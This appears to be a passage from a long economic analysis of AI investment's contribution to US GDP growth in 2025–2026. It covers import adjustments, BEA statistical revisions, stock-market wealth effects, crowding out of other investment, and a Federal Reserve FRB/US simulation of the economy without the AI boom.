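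His import adjustment removes less than a fifth of the gross share, compared with Furman's 75%. Part of the reason is that much of his total is software, which American workers mostly write. He also offsets imports with exports. His handling of prices may matter just as much. He calculates real imports using a price index for electronic components, and chip prices have surged. If finished servers rose less in price than components, he has understated the growth in real imports. BEA uses different price indexes for investment, so an imported server no longer cancels out between investment and imports as it should.

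The investment research firm Morningstar disputes the zero estimate. Its *5 myths about AI’s economic impact, and what the data actually shows* uses official figures to put AI's contribution at 0.4 percentage points in 2025. Morningstar argues that economists who arrive at zero overlook the buildings, the non-IT equipment in data centres, and the fact that the national accounts treat spending on AI services as investment in intangible assets.

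The argument about buildings is correct but involves little money, as Chinn found when he considered adding construction. The treatment of AI services could matter more, since American companies supply most of them. Its effect is hard to check because those purchases are counted together with other software.

### Did AI spending keep the US out of recession?

In *An Overview of the Macroeconomics of AI in the U.S.*, published by the Economic Policy Institute (EPI), a Washington think tank, EPI's Josh Bivens rejected, at least for now, the idea that only AI spending had kept the economy from shrinking in the first half of 2025. Some commentators had drawn that conclusion from the period's weak growth.

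Bivens counted data centre and power construction, information processing equipment, software, and research and development. These categories contributed 0.4 percentage points to growth in an average year from 2007 to 2019, and 0.76 points in the first half of 2025. He argues that only the increase of about 0.35 points could reasonably be attributed to AI, because businesses were buying computers and software long before the boom.

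GDP grew by 2.2% over the four quarters of 2025. Subtracting 0.35 points leaves growth of nearly 2%, which is far from a recession. The 0.35 points still include imports. Bivens guessed that a third or more of the equipment might be imported. If Furman's shares are closer to the truth, the American part of the excess was smaller than Bivens thought, which strengthens his conclusion.

His argument is weakest for the first half of 2025. GDP shrank slightly in the first quarter, and the economy had much less room for a loss of spending than the full-year figure suggests. But companies were also importing a lot of AI equipment at the time. S&P Global reported that imports of computers and peripherals had grown by nearly 60% in a year. It also calculated that data centres and high-tech spending supplied 80% of the growth in private domestic demand in that half-year. The 80% figure is weaker evidence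 for the recession story than it seems, because the measure leaves out trade and so counts a server imported from Taiwan in full.

Business investment outside the AI categories was falling, and Bivens thought the claim could become true later. He considered the extra spending by households whose shares had risen more important than AI investment. Rounding up generously, he estimated that the two together added nearly one percentage point to growth over a year. He thought losing both quickly could come close to causing a recession.

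### Objections to subtracting imports

One objection is that imported chips go into many things besides data centres. Subtracting chips that went into cars and washing machines from AI spending makes the result too low.

This is a fair criticism of any series that includes all semiconductors, such as Chinn's, but it is less of a problem for finished computers. According to Apricitas' *The Tariff Exemption Behind the AI Boom*, most US imports from Taiwan in 2025 were large computer systems built for data centre racks. Those imports had nearly quintupled since the start of the year, and GPUs shipped on their own were only a small part of the trade. But in the second quarter of 2026, semiconductor imports jumped while equipment imports fell slightly, as Chinn noted on Econbrowser, so estimates for that quarter depend heavily on whether they include chips.

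Timing causes more trouble. Suppose a company imports a $10 million server in September, keeps it in a warehouse and installs it in November. GDP doesn't change in either quarter:

- In the third quarter, imports subtract $10 million and inventories add $10 million.
- In the fourth quarter, equipment investment adds $10 million and inventories subtract $10 million.

An analyst who compares imports only with equipment investment, leaving out inventories, will wrongly conclude that the AI boom subtracted $10 million from GDP in the third quarter and added $10 million in the fourth. The two errors cancel out over the half-year.

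Something like this probably happened in 2026. Euler's analysts linked the third-quarter rise in AI imports to a 15% tariff, due to start on 4 December, on polysilicon products such as the wafers used to make chips. According to Kommersant, buyers increased their orders as the date approached. If they stored some of those goods, Chinn's third-quarter balance understates AI investment, and his fourth-quarter figure may overstate it. Inventories could also explain part of the jump in the Federal Reserve economists' estimate from 0.14 to 0.73 points in a single quarter.

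In Econbrowser's *Does Slowing AI-Related Imports Mean Slowing Investment?*, Chinn tested whether imports reliably arrive before the investment they supply. He found some evidence that past import growth helps predict investment growth, but no clear link between one quarter's imports and the next quarter's investment. Shifting the import series by a quarter therefore can't fix the timing mismatch. Adding up four quarters or more is safer, because companies install most imports in the year they arrive.

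The hardest objection to subtracting every AI import from AI investment is that it assumes companies and households would not have imported anything else without the boom. Furman notes that the overall US trade balance has hardly changed. The AI part of the deficit has surged, but the rest has shrunk. If AI imports replaced other imports, and Americans bought domestic goods in place of those other imports, then the boom worsened the trade balance less than the subtraction implies.

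But tariffs, rather than the boom, may have shrunk the rest of the deficit. The government raised tariffs on many goods in 2025 but largely exempted AI equipment, and that alone would have shifted imports towards AI equipment.

Waugh dealt with the problem by counting only the growth in AI trade that exceeded the pace of other trade since 2023. Without that extra growth, the 2025 goods deficit would have been about $194 billion smaller, according to Fortune (2026). That is roughly 0.6% of GDP, built up over two years. It is much less than the total value of AI imports, because the country was already importing plenty of computers and electrical equipment in 2023. His method still assumes that the AI boom had no effect on other trade.

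Subtracting imports shows how much of the AI spending paid for American production. It doesn't show what the boom caused, and the economists who calculate import-adjusted shares mostly say so. Chinn points out that the short-run effect on the economy depends on multipliers, which measure how much further spending each dollar of investment or imports sets off or prevents.

### What is left of Wood's 48%

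Adjusting Wood's figure for imports requires guessing how much of the 48% was equipment, so the adjusted shares are only illustrative. The table below adjusts both his figure and the 34% that results from correcting it for chained dollars.

| Import adjustment | Starting from 48% | Starting from 34% |
|---|---|---|
| None | 48% | 34% |
| The same proportion that Knightley removes | 39% | 28% |
| 90% of equipment comes from abroad, and no software or construction | 19% | 14% |
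| 75% of everything comes from abroad | 12% | 9% |

The bottom row subtracts too much for imports because Furman's 75% applies to computers, communications equipment and buildings, whereas Wood probably counted software too. Knightley's adjustment probably subtracts too little because of the price index he uses.

The 90% row depends on how much of the rise was equipment. BEA's series suggest that equipment made up about two thirds of the rise in the first three of Wood's four quarters, and the table assumes the same for the whole year. Subtracting imports therefore removes 90% of two thirds, or 60%, of the gross share. Starting from the corrected figure, AI-related investment made up about 14% of growth, with a plausible range of 9% to 28%. Chinn's rough balance would put the share near zero, but using his import series probably subtracts too much.

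A 14% share of growth is about 0.3 of the 2.1 percentage points. Most of that is software, where the evidence of an AI boom is weakest. Equipment adds only about 0.05 points after subtracting imports. Data centre buildings might add another 0.04 points, based on Bivens's figure for EPI from an earlier year. Equipment and buildings together therefore contributed about 0.1 points, which is also Goldman's estimate.

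## What the official statistics miss, misprice and revise

All of these shares, whether or not they adjust for imports, depend on BEA's figures. BEA has no series called "AI investment", and some AI spending is probably missing from its investment totals. Since Wood wrote, it has also revised its growth figures for most of the disputed quarters. Some of these problems raise the share and others lower it, and some affect the import-adjusted share but hardly change the gross one.

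### What each public series covers

Soto and colleagues compiled the public data that come closest to measuring AI investment. Every series either includes spending unrelated to AI or leaves out some AI investment.

| Series | What it covers | Main problem |
|---|---|---|
| Capital expenditure in company accounts | Hyperscalers' spending on buildings, land, servers and networking equipment | Includes non-AI spending and leaves out data centres they lease |
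| Census Bureau data centre construction | Private building work, monthly | Leaves out the equipment, which is worth more than the buildings |
| BEA investment in computers and peripherals | Servers and all other business computers | Includes ordinary office computers |
| BEA investment in communications equipment | Networking equipment, among other things | Includes mobile phones and broadcasting equipment |
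| Investment in power facilities | Electricity supply for data centres and everyone else | Includes power for factories and other users |
| Federal Reserve index of semiconductor production | Chips and components made in the United States | Leaves out imported chips |

A large part of company accounts can be unrelated to AI. Amazon spends more than any other hyperscaler, but servers and networking equipment made up only about a third of its property and equipment at the end of 2025. Leasing creates the opposite error, an undercount, which is growing because hyperscalers are leasing more of their capacity.

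Many economists deal with the mixed categories by extending the pre-2023 trend and counting all spending above it as AI. Soto and colleagues warn that this becomes less reliable with time, because other changes also move spending away from the old trend. For example, if thousands of companies replaced their office laptops in 2026, this method would count the extra spending as AI.

### Prices of computers and chips

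BEA calculates real investment by dividing the dollars spent by a price index that is supposed to hold equipment quality constant. A server that costs the same as last year's but does twice the work has halved in price by this standard.

Suppose businesses spend $200 billion on servers one year and $300 billion the next. The real increase depends on the index:

- If prices are flat, real investment rises by 50%.
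- If quality-adjusted prices fall by 20%, it rises by 87.5%.
- If they rise by 20%, it rises by 25%.

In a category worth 1% of GDP, the same $100 billion of extra spending would add 0.5, about 0.9 or 0.25 percentage points to growth.

In 2026, prices are falling for some parts of a data-centre computer and rising for others. Soto and colleagues report that the cost of leading GPUs has fallen steeply for years relative to their computing power and how fast they move data. Memory has become scarce, and Carollo and colleagues found that prices had risen for memory chips and other direct inputs to data centres. Soto and colleagues suggest tracking the cost of memory through South Korean export prices, since Samsung and SK Hynix make roughly 70% of the world's DRAM, the standard type of computer memory.

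A price index makes AI's gross share too low if it misses improvements in GPUs, and too high if it misses the rise in memory prices. It is hard to tell which error is larger. Company accounts report spending in dollars without adjusting for these changes, so part of the growth in hyperscalers' spending in 2026 reflects higher memory prices rather than more computing power.

These errors matter much less for GDP itself, because mistakes in measuring an imported server roughly cancel out between investment and imports as long as the price indexes match.

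Software prices have risen too, which Carollo and colleagues think may partly reflect new AI features. If part of the increase pays for a better product, a price index that counts all of it as inflation understates real software investment. The increases in hardware and software prices were large enough to raise headline inflation, the rate for all consumer goods and services. Even households that have never used a chatbot therefore pay more because of the AI boom, for instance when they buy a laptop.

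BEA improved several price indexes in September 2026. The changes listed in its *Preview of the 2026 Annual Update of the National Economic Accounts* (2026) cover consumer spending on software, legal services and investment advice, but not computers bought by businesses.

### Servers that cloud companies build themselves

BEA estimates equipment investment largely by tracking goods. It starts with what American factories ship, adds imports, and subtracts exports and whatever goes to other kinds of buyers. This works well when a company buys a finished server, but less well when a cloud company buys chips and assembles the servers itself, because the statistics normally treat a chip as a part that will later go into someone's finished product.

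Suppose a cloud company imports $1 billion of chips and spends $100 million on American labour to build servers from them. Investment should rise by $1.1 billion and imports by $1 billion, so GDP should rise by $100 million. If no manufacturer reports selling a server, BEA may record the imports but miss the investment, which would lower measured GDP by $1 billion.

This error lowers the gross share and lowers the import-adjusted share even more, because the calculation subtracts chips that it never added. It could partly explain why AI imports seemed to rise by more than equipment investment in Chinn's third-quarter figures. It may also account for some of the semiconductor investment that Goldman believes official statistics undercount.

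The undercount was probably small in 2025, when most US imports from Taiwan were complete computer systems. It may have grown since, because chip imports jumped in the second quarter of 2026. But the jump doesn't prove that investment is missing, because contract manufacturers in the United States also buy imported chips, and BEA can count the finished servers they sell.

### American chips made abroad

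Nvidia designs its chips in California and has them made in Taiwan. When an American company imports a server containing those chips, the price covers Nvidia's design work and profit as well as the manufacturing.

A $30,000 imported server might include $12,000 that pays for American chip design. The investment and the import cancel out in GDP, so the design work counts only if the $12,000 is also recorded as an American export, such as a licence fee or the profit on chips that the designer bought and resold abroad. GDP leaves it out if the designer books that income in a foreign subsidiary or the trade surveys miss it.

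Even when BEA counts the export correctly, economists who subtract only computer and chip imports will miss it, because it is recorded in a different part of the trade accounts. Their import-adjusted shares are therefore too low. The gross share barely changes, since investment already includes the full $30,000.

The true American share of AI equipment spending is therefore probably larger than Furman's 10% for computers implies, but the published trade tables don't show how much larger. Much of the income from design goes to shareholders and a fairly small number of engineers, so it may support less further spending in the United States than construction wages do.

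### Research and model training

GDP counts research and in-house software as investment. BEA values both mainly by what they cost to produce, such as salaries. In principle, developing a new AI model counts as this kind of investment.

In practice, much of this spending may be recorded as a running cost. Brookings' *Counting AI* argues that this causes official figures to understate AI's effect on the economy, and describes it as a more pressing version of an old problem. Earlier research found that, as of 2003, about $800 billion a year of business spending on intangible assets went uncounted. These assets, such as brands and ways of organising work, last for years but have no physical form.

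How statisticians classify the cost of training an AI model can make a big difference to GDP. Suppose an AI lab rents $1 billion of computing power to train a model that it will sell for the next two years. If statisticians count the rent as a running cost, it is income for the cloud company and an equal expense for the lab, so the training adds nothing to GDP until customers pay for the model. If they count it as investment, GDP rises by $1 billion in the year of the training.

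Leaving research spending out of the statistics understates both AI investment and GDP, and including it would usually raise AI's share of growth. Wood's September estimate implies that AI investment accounted for about $240 billion of a $500 billion rise in GDP. If both figures omitted another $50 billion of growth in model development, the corrected share would be 53% instead of 48%. Only growth in the missing spending affects the share, because a constant amount would add nothing to the growth of either.

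BEA will probably capture some of this later, when its annual updates add the National Science Foundation's surveys of research spending, which arrive long after the first GDP estimates.

### How revisions change the answer

On 29 October 2026, BEA estimated that the economy grew at an annual rate of 3.4% in the third quarter. Rainey (2026), in *US Economic Growth Jumps on Massive AI Investment*, attributed this growth to business investment, which rose at a 12.7% rate, the fastest since 2020, with computers up 37.4% and software up 9.6%. Four weeks later, BEA raised its estimate to 4.3%, mostly because of stronger investment and consumer spending.

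About a third of that revision came from prices. BEA revised current-dollar GDP growth up by only 0.6 percentage points, from 5.6% to 6.2%, and lower measured inflation accounts for the rest. BEA left its estimate of consumer price inflation unchanged, so it must have lowered its estimates of inflation for things that businesses or the government buy. Some of the "stronger investment" may therefore be the same spending divided by a lower price index.

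President Donald Trump quickly called for an investigation and alleged that the revision was deliberate, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Calls for Probe After U.S. Q3 GDP Growth Revised to 4.3%* (2026). Gross domestic income, which measures the same output by adding up what people and companies earned from it, grew at a 4.4% rate, which supports the higher figure. BEA will publish its third estimate on 23 December.

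After the revision, Slok's 65% could be too high or too low. The share falls to 58% if none of the added growth was AI investment and rises to 68% if all of it was. BEA revised AI-related investment upward, as Econbrowser shows, so 58% is probably too low. BEA also raised its figure for AI-related imports.

The annual update on 30 September revised more quarters, covering the start of 2021 to the first quarter of 2026, according to BEA's *Information on 2026 Annual Updates*. BEA's *GDP (Third Estimate), Industries, Corporate Profits, State GDP, and State Personal Income* (2026), published the same day as the update, also raised the estimate of second-quarter 2026 growth from 1.5% to 2.2%, attributing the revision to stronger investment, consumer spending and government spending.

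The new figures for early 2025 do the most damage to a published share. Instead of −0.6% and 3.8%, the growth rates for the first two quarters of that year are now 0.1% and 4%, as Brown (2026), in *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter*, reported. Growth over the half-year rises from 0.8% to 1.0%:

Furman's share: 92% × (0.785 ÷ 1.01) = about 72%

This assumes that AI-related investment didn't change. Using the contribution formula instead of chained dollars, the share drops from 66% to about 51%. Revising half a year's growth by about a quarter of a percentage point has therefore considerably weakened the best-known statistic of the AI boom, that almost nothing else was growing. The contraction in the first quarter of 2025, which made the recession story plausible, has also disappeared.

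Wood's estimate of 48% changes less. The new figures for 2026 alone would lower it to about 42%, but BEA also cut growth in the last quarter of 2025 from 0.5% to 0.2%. With both revisions, and growth in the third quarter of 2025 left at 4.4%, the estimate becomes about 44%.

Revisions to trade data matter too, though they don't change the numerator of the gross share. Before the annual update, BEA (2026) raised first-quarter 2026 growth by half a percentage point, mainly because it lowered its estimate of imports, including capital goods. Such a revision can raise the import-adjusted share even if the estimate of companies' server purchases stays the same.

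BEA is likely to revise its figures again. The tax returns it added in September were for 2023, and it did not yet have even preliminary data for 2024. Its figures for 2025 and 2026, when the AI boom was largest, still depend on quicker, less complete sources.

### Output gained by using AI

Even perfect investment statistics would show only what it costs to build AI. They wouldn't show what people produce with it.

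Suppose an insurer pays for an AI service and handles 10% more claims with the same staff. The extra output enters GDP as insurance, mostly under household consumption, so it isn't included in any measure of investment's share of growth. The fee for the AI service is a cost of producing that insurance, so GDP doesn't count it a second time. Soto and colleagues point out that AI's contribution may be spread this way across all the industries that use it.

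Some gains may not appear in GDP at all. In many services, statisticians infer output from revenue. If AI makes translation much cheaper, a translation agency's revenue may fall even as it translates more, and the statistics will show a decline in output unless the price index reflects the lower prices.

The gains seem small so far. Carollo and colleagues found little effect of AI on economy-wide productivity (output per unit of input, usually an hour of work). US productivity growth has picked up in recent years, but they conclude that the pickup mostly began before generative AI spread. They still expect large and lasting effects eventually, and note that most companies use AI lightly or not at all.

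Soto and colleagues sorted industries into three groups by how exposed their work is to AI, because any effect on productivity should appear first in the most exposed group. Productivity has grown faster in that group, which includes finance, information and professional services. But the trends in all three groups have been fairly steady over time, so the gap is weak evidence that AI has raised productivity.

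*AI, Productivity, and Work* (Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues, 2026) surveyed executives at US companies and found a similar pattern. AI use was widespread but shallow. The executives reported productivity gains and expected larger ones, but the measured gains were smaller than those they perceived. Experiments that show a programmer finishing a task faster don't establish that the company is more productive, because it may still have to wait for testing, approval or customers.

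The economist Alex Imas reads the data more favourably. In a March 2026 update to *What is the impact of AI on productivity?*, Imas wrote that a large upward revision to the aggregate data had begun to show signs of gains from AI. BEA's later upward revisions to growth in 2026 could strengthen that case if hours worked did not rise as well. But productivity can grow faster for reasons other than AI, and the timing of the pickup supports Carollo and colleagues' caution.

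If Imas is right, AI investment's share of growth could fall. Higher productivity would raise GDP in insurance, translation and every other industry that uses AI, but AI investment would still include only spending on computers, software and buildings.

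## Simulations of the economy without the AI boom

If an electrician spends a year wiring a data centre in Virginia, an accounting share of AI investment includes all twelve months of her work. Without the data centre, she might have spent three months out of work and then nine months wiring a hospital. A counterfactual, which estimates what would have happened without the AI boom, would therefore include only the three months of work she gained.

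Lenders would have found other borrowers too, and the Federal Reserve (the Fed), the US central bank, would probably have set lower interest rates. When Furman published his 92% figure in 2025, he guessed that lower interest rates and electricity prices might have replaced about half the growth from AI, as Fortune reported.

The right fraction depends on how many people would otherwise have been idle. In a deep recession, the electrician might not have found the hospital job, and the accounting share would be close to correct. But Furman describes the 2026 economy as already at what the Fed considers full employment, with inflation above the Fed's target. Most builders could therefore have found other work, and the Fed has a reason to offset extra demand.

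In November 2026 Furman replaced the guess with a simulation. Chinn (2026) recommended it in *Furman and FRB/US on the AI Boom’s Impact* to anyone who wants a "more general equilibrium view", which follows a change in one market through all the others.

### How the Fed's model works

Furman used FRB/US, a model of the US economy that Fed staff have relied on for forecasting and policy analysis since 1996. It has 284 equations, and the staff estimated about 60 of them from decades of data. Brayton, Laubach and Reifschneider (2014), in *The FRB/US Model*, describe the main parts:

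- **Households.** Some spend all their income every quarter. The rest spend according to what they expect to earn and own over their lives, and they adjust slowly when their wealth changes.
- **Businesses.** They invest more when they expect to sell more, and less when capital becomes more expensive. They adjust slowly too.
- **Share prices.** These equal the present value of future company profits, so they fall when long-term interest rates rise.
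- **Interest rates.** The Fed sets its short-term rate by a formula. Mortgage and corporate bond rates depend on where people expect that rate to go, plus a premium for risk.
- **Supply.** The amount the economy can sustainably produce depends on its workers, capital, energy and productivity.

Furman kept the model's default formula for the Fed. In its usual form it is:

target rate = neutral real rate + inflation + 0.5 × (inflation − 2%) + output gap

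actual rate = 0.85 × last quarter's rate + 0.15 × target rate

The output gap is the percentage by which GDP exceeds its sustainable level. If AI spending pushes GDP 0.3% further above that level, the target rate rises by 0.3 percentage points. The actual rate rises by only 0.045 points in the first quarter, then gradually approaches the target.

An economist runs the model with and without a change, and the difference between the two runs is the estimated effect. Suppose a cloud company spends an extra $1 billion on a data centre and its servers, and $750 million of that goes abroad. The other $250 million goes to American builders and suppliers, who spend part of it in shops and restaurants. Output rises, unemployment falls, and the Fed raises interest rates a little, which reduces house building and other investment. The final effect on GDP can be larger or smaller than $250 million, depending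 on whether the extra consumer spending outweighs the lost investment.

### Furman's results

Furman added the boom to the model as an increase in spending on computers, communications equipment and data centre construction above its 2015–2022 trend. The increase starts in mid-2024 and reaches 1.3% of GDP by the third quarter of 2026. He assumed that 75% of it was imported.

The simulations include runs with and without the stock market boom, and extend the data centre boom to the end of 2028 under two assumptions about future spending.

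| Simulation | Effect on GDP | Effect on the unemployment rate |
|---|---|---|
| Data centres only, third quarter of 2026 | +0.3% | −0.1 points |
| Data centres and share prices, third quarter of 2026 | +0.6% | −0.3 points |
| Data centres only, end of 2028, if the extra spending levels off at 1.6% of GDP | +0.45% | −0.25 points |
| Data centres only, end of 2028, if it keeps growing by half a percent of GDP a year | +0.7% | −0.35 points |

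The 0.3% from data centres is roughly what companies spent on American production. The model's other effects must therefore have roughly cancelled out by late 2026, with the builders' extra consumer spending offsetting the investment lost to higher interest rates.

The fall in unemployment is small relative to the sums involved. In a labour force of about 170 million, 0.1 percentage points is about 170,000 people. Including the effect of the stock market boom raises the total to about half a million.

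### Comparing the results with shares of growth

Furman's 0.6% effect on the level of GDP built up over more than two years, so dividing it by one year's growth rate would be a mistake.

From mid-2024 to the third quarter of 2026 is nine quarters. Spread evenly, the data centre effect comes to 0.13 percentage points a year:

0.3 ÷ 2.25 = 0.13

GDP grew by about 2.5% a year over that time, so data centres caused about 5% of growth. Including share prices raises the contribution to 0.27 percentage points a year, or about 11% of growth.

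Spreading the effect evenly probably understates it in Wood's four quarters, because spending was rising fastest towards the end. If half the total effect arrived between mid-2025 and mid-2026, when GDP grew by 2.3% on BEA's latest figures, data centres account for about 7% of growth, or 13% with share prices. Even if the whole effect had arrived in that year, they would account for only 13%, or 26% with share prices, compared with Wood's estimate of about 44% on the same GDP figures.

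The boom's contribution to growth shrinks once spending stops rising. In Furman's simulation where the extra spending levels off at 1.6% of GDP, companies keep buying servers at a record pace through 2028. But the effect on GDP grows only from 0.3% to 0.45%, which is less than 0.1 percentage points a year.

### How share prices affect consumption

When shares rise in value, their owners feel richer and spend some of the gain. Economists call this the wealth effect and usually measure it in cents of extra spending a year for each extra dollar of wealth.

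Suppose Americans' shares rise in value by $5 trillion and each extra dollar of wealth leads to 2.7 cents of extra spending:

$5 trillion × 0.027 = $135 billion a year

The extra $135 billion of consumption is about 0.4% of GDP, minus whatever households spend on imports. If households spent only 1 cent per dollar of added stock wealth, the increase would be $50 billion. Consumption stays higher for as long as the shares keep their value, but the wealth effect stops adding to growth if share prices level off.

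Spending a few cents of each extra dollar of stock wealth is consistent with who owns shares. *Stock Market Returns and Consumption*, by Di Maggio, Kermani and Majlesi, used Swedish data and found that the poorer half of households spent 23 cents of each extra dollar from rising share prices, while the richest 30% spent about 3 cents. Rich households own most American shares too, so the national average should be close to the lower number.

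Estimates of the recent wealth effect still differ a lot. The largest comes from two economists at the French central bank, Bigot and Espic (2026), in *Are stock market valuations fuelling US consumption?* They attribute about half of the 2% growth in US consumption in 2025 to gains in share wealth, using the 2.7 cents in the example above. Their calculation builds on work at the Federal Reserve Board and treats income groups separately, according to Econbrowser's *How Much Is the Stock Market Boom Fueling Consumption?*

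| Estimate | What it covers | Period | Approximate effect on GDP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bigot and Espic | All shares | 2025 | 0.7 points, if none of the spending went on imports |
| Pantheon | Technology shares | Year to the fourth quarter of 2025 | 0.3 points |
| Furman | The stock market boom, after the Fed's response | Level in the third quarter of 2026 | 0.3% |
| Goldman Sachs | Wealth effect | Past year | 0.25% |
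| INSEE | Asset prices, as a channel for AI | 2025 | 0.1 points |

The first two figures in the last column were converted to percentage points of GDP growth. Consumption is nearly 70% of GDP, so one percentage point of consumption growth adds about 0.7 points to GDP growth. Pantheon's economists in effect credited spending from technology-stock gains with roughly 14% of the year's 2.2% growth, or about 0.3 points.

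Much of the gap between the French estimate and those from Pantheon and Goldman comes from which shares they count. Furman calculates that seven companies account for about two fifths of the rise in the value of US public companies since ChatGPT launched. Two fifths of 0.7 points is 0.28, which is close to both their figures.

Even two fifths may be too large a share to attribute to AI. The seven companies' combined value more than tripled while the rest of the market rose by about half. If the seven would also have risen by half without AI, their gains beyond that make up only about 30% of the market's total rise, which reduces the AI part of the French estimate to about 0.2 points. But some of the gains at other companies, such as power suppliers, also came from AI.

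Estimates of the wealth effect also depend on the period they cover. Goldman's analysts estimated that wealth effects, including those from house prices, took 0.2 percentage points off annualised consumption growth in the second quarter of 2025 and added 0.3 points in the third (investingLive, 2025). An estimate for calendar year 2025 therefore includes both the drag and the boost, while one for the year to late 2026 excludes the drag. This could partly explain why INSEE (2026), the French statistics institute, estimated only 0.1 points.

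Furman's figure is also lower than the direct effect of share prices on spending, because it includes the effect of the higher interest rates that follow. The other estimates appear to measure the increase in spending before the Fed reacts.

### Is the wealth effect 3 cents or 1 cent?

Eight days after publishing his simulation, Furman argued that the wealth effect since the pandemic has been only about 1 cent on the dollar, well below the conventional 3 cents. Baker (2026) disputes this in *Mysteries of the AI Bubble*. As Baker describes it, Furman's argument is that stock wealth has grown enormously in five years, but consumption is not an especially high share of GDP. If households had spent 3 cents of every new dollar of wealth, the increase in consumption should be visible.

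Baker, an economist who has long warned of an AI bubble, suggests that some of the missing spending went into buying homes. A family that sells $200,000 of Nvidia shares for a down payment probably thinks of the money as spent, but the national accounts record a home purchase as investment, which is a form of saving, so consumption doesn't rise.

This could explain why consumption looks low, but it doesn't imply a large effect on GDP. If the family buys an existing house, the purchase adds little to GDP beyond fees to agents and lawyers. Only a newly built house adds much, and house building has been weak.

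Other researchers think the wealth effect has become stronger. *Downside Risk to the Stock Market and Consumption* (Mitra and Rapach, 2026) combined data on household wealth, how much of it is in shares, and how much households spend from each extra dollar, and found that consumption now responds more to changes in stock market wealth than it used to. Oxford Economics' *US Consumers still riding the “wealth effect” coattails* (2025) also reported that the effect had strengthened over 15 years, and attributed almost a third of the rise in consumer spending since the start of the pandemic to gains in net wealth.

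Furman's evidence is suggestive but not conclusive, because it rests on a single national ratio, and high interest rates and tariffs may have held consumption down by about as much as share prices pushed it up. If Furman is right about the 1 cent, the stock market part of his simulation is probably too large. Assuming FRB/US uses something near the conventional 3 cents, the 0.3% would shrink to about 0.1%, and the combined effect of data centres and share prices would be 0.4% of GDP instead of 0.6%.

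### Other investment that fell during the boom

Business investment has reached its highest share of GDP since 1982, but most kinds of investment unrelated to AI have weakened. Furman calculates that private investment outside computers, communications equipment and data centres fell from 16.8% of GDP in 2023–24 to 16.1%. Over the past year, construction outside housing, data centres and power fell by 13% after adjusting for building costs. Factory construction fell by 22%, and office and warehouse construction each fell by 13%. House building also declined.

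AI spending rose by 1.3% of GDP above its trend while other investment fell by 0.7% of GDP. One possible explanation is crowding out, in which AI takes workers, materials and loans that other projects would have used. If crowding out explains the whole fall, each extra dollar of AI spending displaced about 54 cents of other investment.

Other investment fell from 16.8% of GDP in 2023–24 to 16.1%, but GDP grew by roughly 18% in current dollars from its average in those years, so other investment still grew by more than a tenth before adjusting for inflation. The category also includes software and power plants, which have been growing, so the rest of it fell by more than 0.7 percentage points as a share of GDP.

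AI could have caused some of this through interest rates. In Furman's simulation the boom raises GDP by 0.3% to 0.6%, so the Fed's formula would eventually raise rates by about 0.3 to 0.6 percentage points, before any response to higher inflation. Brayton and colleagues found that raising the Fed's rate by one point lowers output by at most 0.4%, when people form their expectations from past patterns in the data, as Furman assumed. Combining the two gives a rough estimate of the output lost to higher rates:

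0.3 × 0.4 = 0.12% of GDP

0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24% of GDP

Interest rates would therefore explain at most about a third of the 0.7% fall, and probably less, because the Fed moves gradually and some of the lost output is consumption. Housing would take a disproportionate share of the loss because it is the part of the economy most sensitive to interest rates.

This calculation leaves out two other ways AI may have pushed up interest rates. Carollo and colleagues found that AI-related price rises had lifted headline inflation, and the Fed's formula raises the target rate by 0.15 points for every 0.1-point rise in inflation. Heavy borrowing by technology companies could also raise long-term interest rates directly.

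Data centres also compete with other projects for builders and land, and Kenan Institute's *Balancing Growth and Inflation in an AI-Fueled Economy* (2026) describes them bidding up the cost of both. But data centre construction, at about $41 billion a year in mid-2025, is too small to explain most of the fall in other building. A 13% fall in private construction outside housing, data centres and power is roughly $90 billion. To employ all the builders who lost that work, data centre construction would have had to more than triple in a year, growing far faster than computer investment did.

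Other causes explain the pattern better. The 2023–24 baseline was unusually high because companies were building chip and battery factories with help from federal subsidies passed in 2022. Factory construction was likely to fall once those factories were finished. Remote work has reduced demand for offices, and developers built many warehouses during the pandemic. The Fed's steepest rate rises came in 2022 and 2023, before the boom that Furman simulates began. Tariffs have since made steel and other materials more expensive.

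In some cases, the fall in other investment may have helped the AI boom. Electricians who finished a chip factory in Arizona were free to work on a data centre, so the slump in factory building could have made data centres cheaper to build. AI probably caused a noticeable minority of the fall in other investment, mostly in housing, which is consistent with Goldman's view that crowding out has been modest.

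### What the simulation assumes about the Fed

Furman's estimate depends on the Fed following its formula. If the Fed raises rates less than the formula implies, AI adds more to both GDP and inflation.

There is a precedent in the technology boom of the late 1990s, when the Fed's models called for higher interest rates. Alan Greenspan, then its chairman, thought faster productivity growth might have raised how fast the economy could safely grow, and he mostly resisted further increases. Unemployment kept falling and inflation stayed low, as a commentary in Fortune (2026) recounts. The commentary argues that if the Fed tightens until the economy fits its models, it could lose productivity gains for good, because nobody would see the investment that didn't happen.

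Waiting would be riskier for the Fed in 2026 than it was in the late 1990s. Inflation was low then, which gave Greenspan time to wait, but it is now above target and AI is contributing to it.

The results also depend heavily on what people in the model expect. A one-point rise in interest rates lowers output by 0.4% if people learn only from past data, as Furman assumed, but by only 0.1% if they understand how the model economy works, because they then expect the rise to be shorter. In that case, higher rates would displace much less investment. Furman's assumption also means that nobody in his simulation invests or spends more because they have seen what AI can do. Any such optimism enters only through the share prices he adds separately.

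### What the simulation leaves out

The largest omission from Furman's simulation is productivity. The simulation covers only demand, so it excludes what the new data centres help people produce and any other gains from using AI. Furman thinks a small increase in productivity has begun but calls the signs debatable.

Even a lasting productivity gain of 0.3% from AI would eventually add about as much to GDP as the entire data centre boom has so far by Furman's estimate, and it would lower interest rates instead of raising them. This is scaled down from a simulation by Brayton and colleagues of a permanent 1% rise in productivity. At first, output fell 0.8 percentage points further below what the economy could now produce, because spending was slow to catch up. Inflation fell by 0.2 points and the Fed cut its rate by up to 0.4 points. Output caught up with the economy's higher capacity after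 three to four years.

The model is also coarse because it divides business investment only into equipment, intellectual property and buildings, which puts GPUs in the same category as tractors. Furman could change the import share to suit data centres, but the model's equations are estimated from decades of ordinary investment and may miss bottlenecks specific to AI, such as the shortage of memory chips.

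Furman puts the import share at 75%, yet the overall trade balance has barely moved. In *Has the AI Boom Impacted the U.S. Current Account?*, di Giovanni (2026) examines this puzzle for the Federal Reserve Bank of New York. If AI imports replaced other imports, the boom raised GDP by more than Furman found.

No one can check the simulation against actual GDP either, because an effect of 0.1 to 0.3 points a year is too small to detect amid the usual variation in growth. When Brayton and colleagues ran FRB/US 1,000 times with random shocks of the size seen in the past, the central forecast for growth three years ahead was 2.75%, but 30% of the results fell outside 1.0% to 4.7%. Furman calls FRB/US "just one model" and says a full answer needs several approaches.

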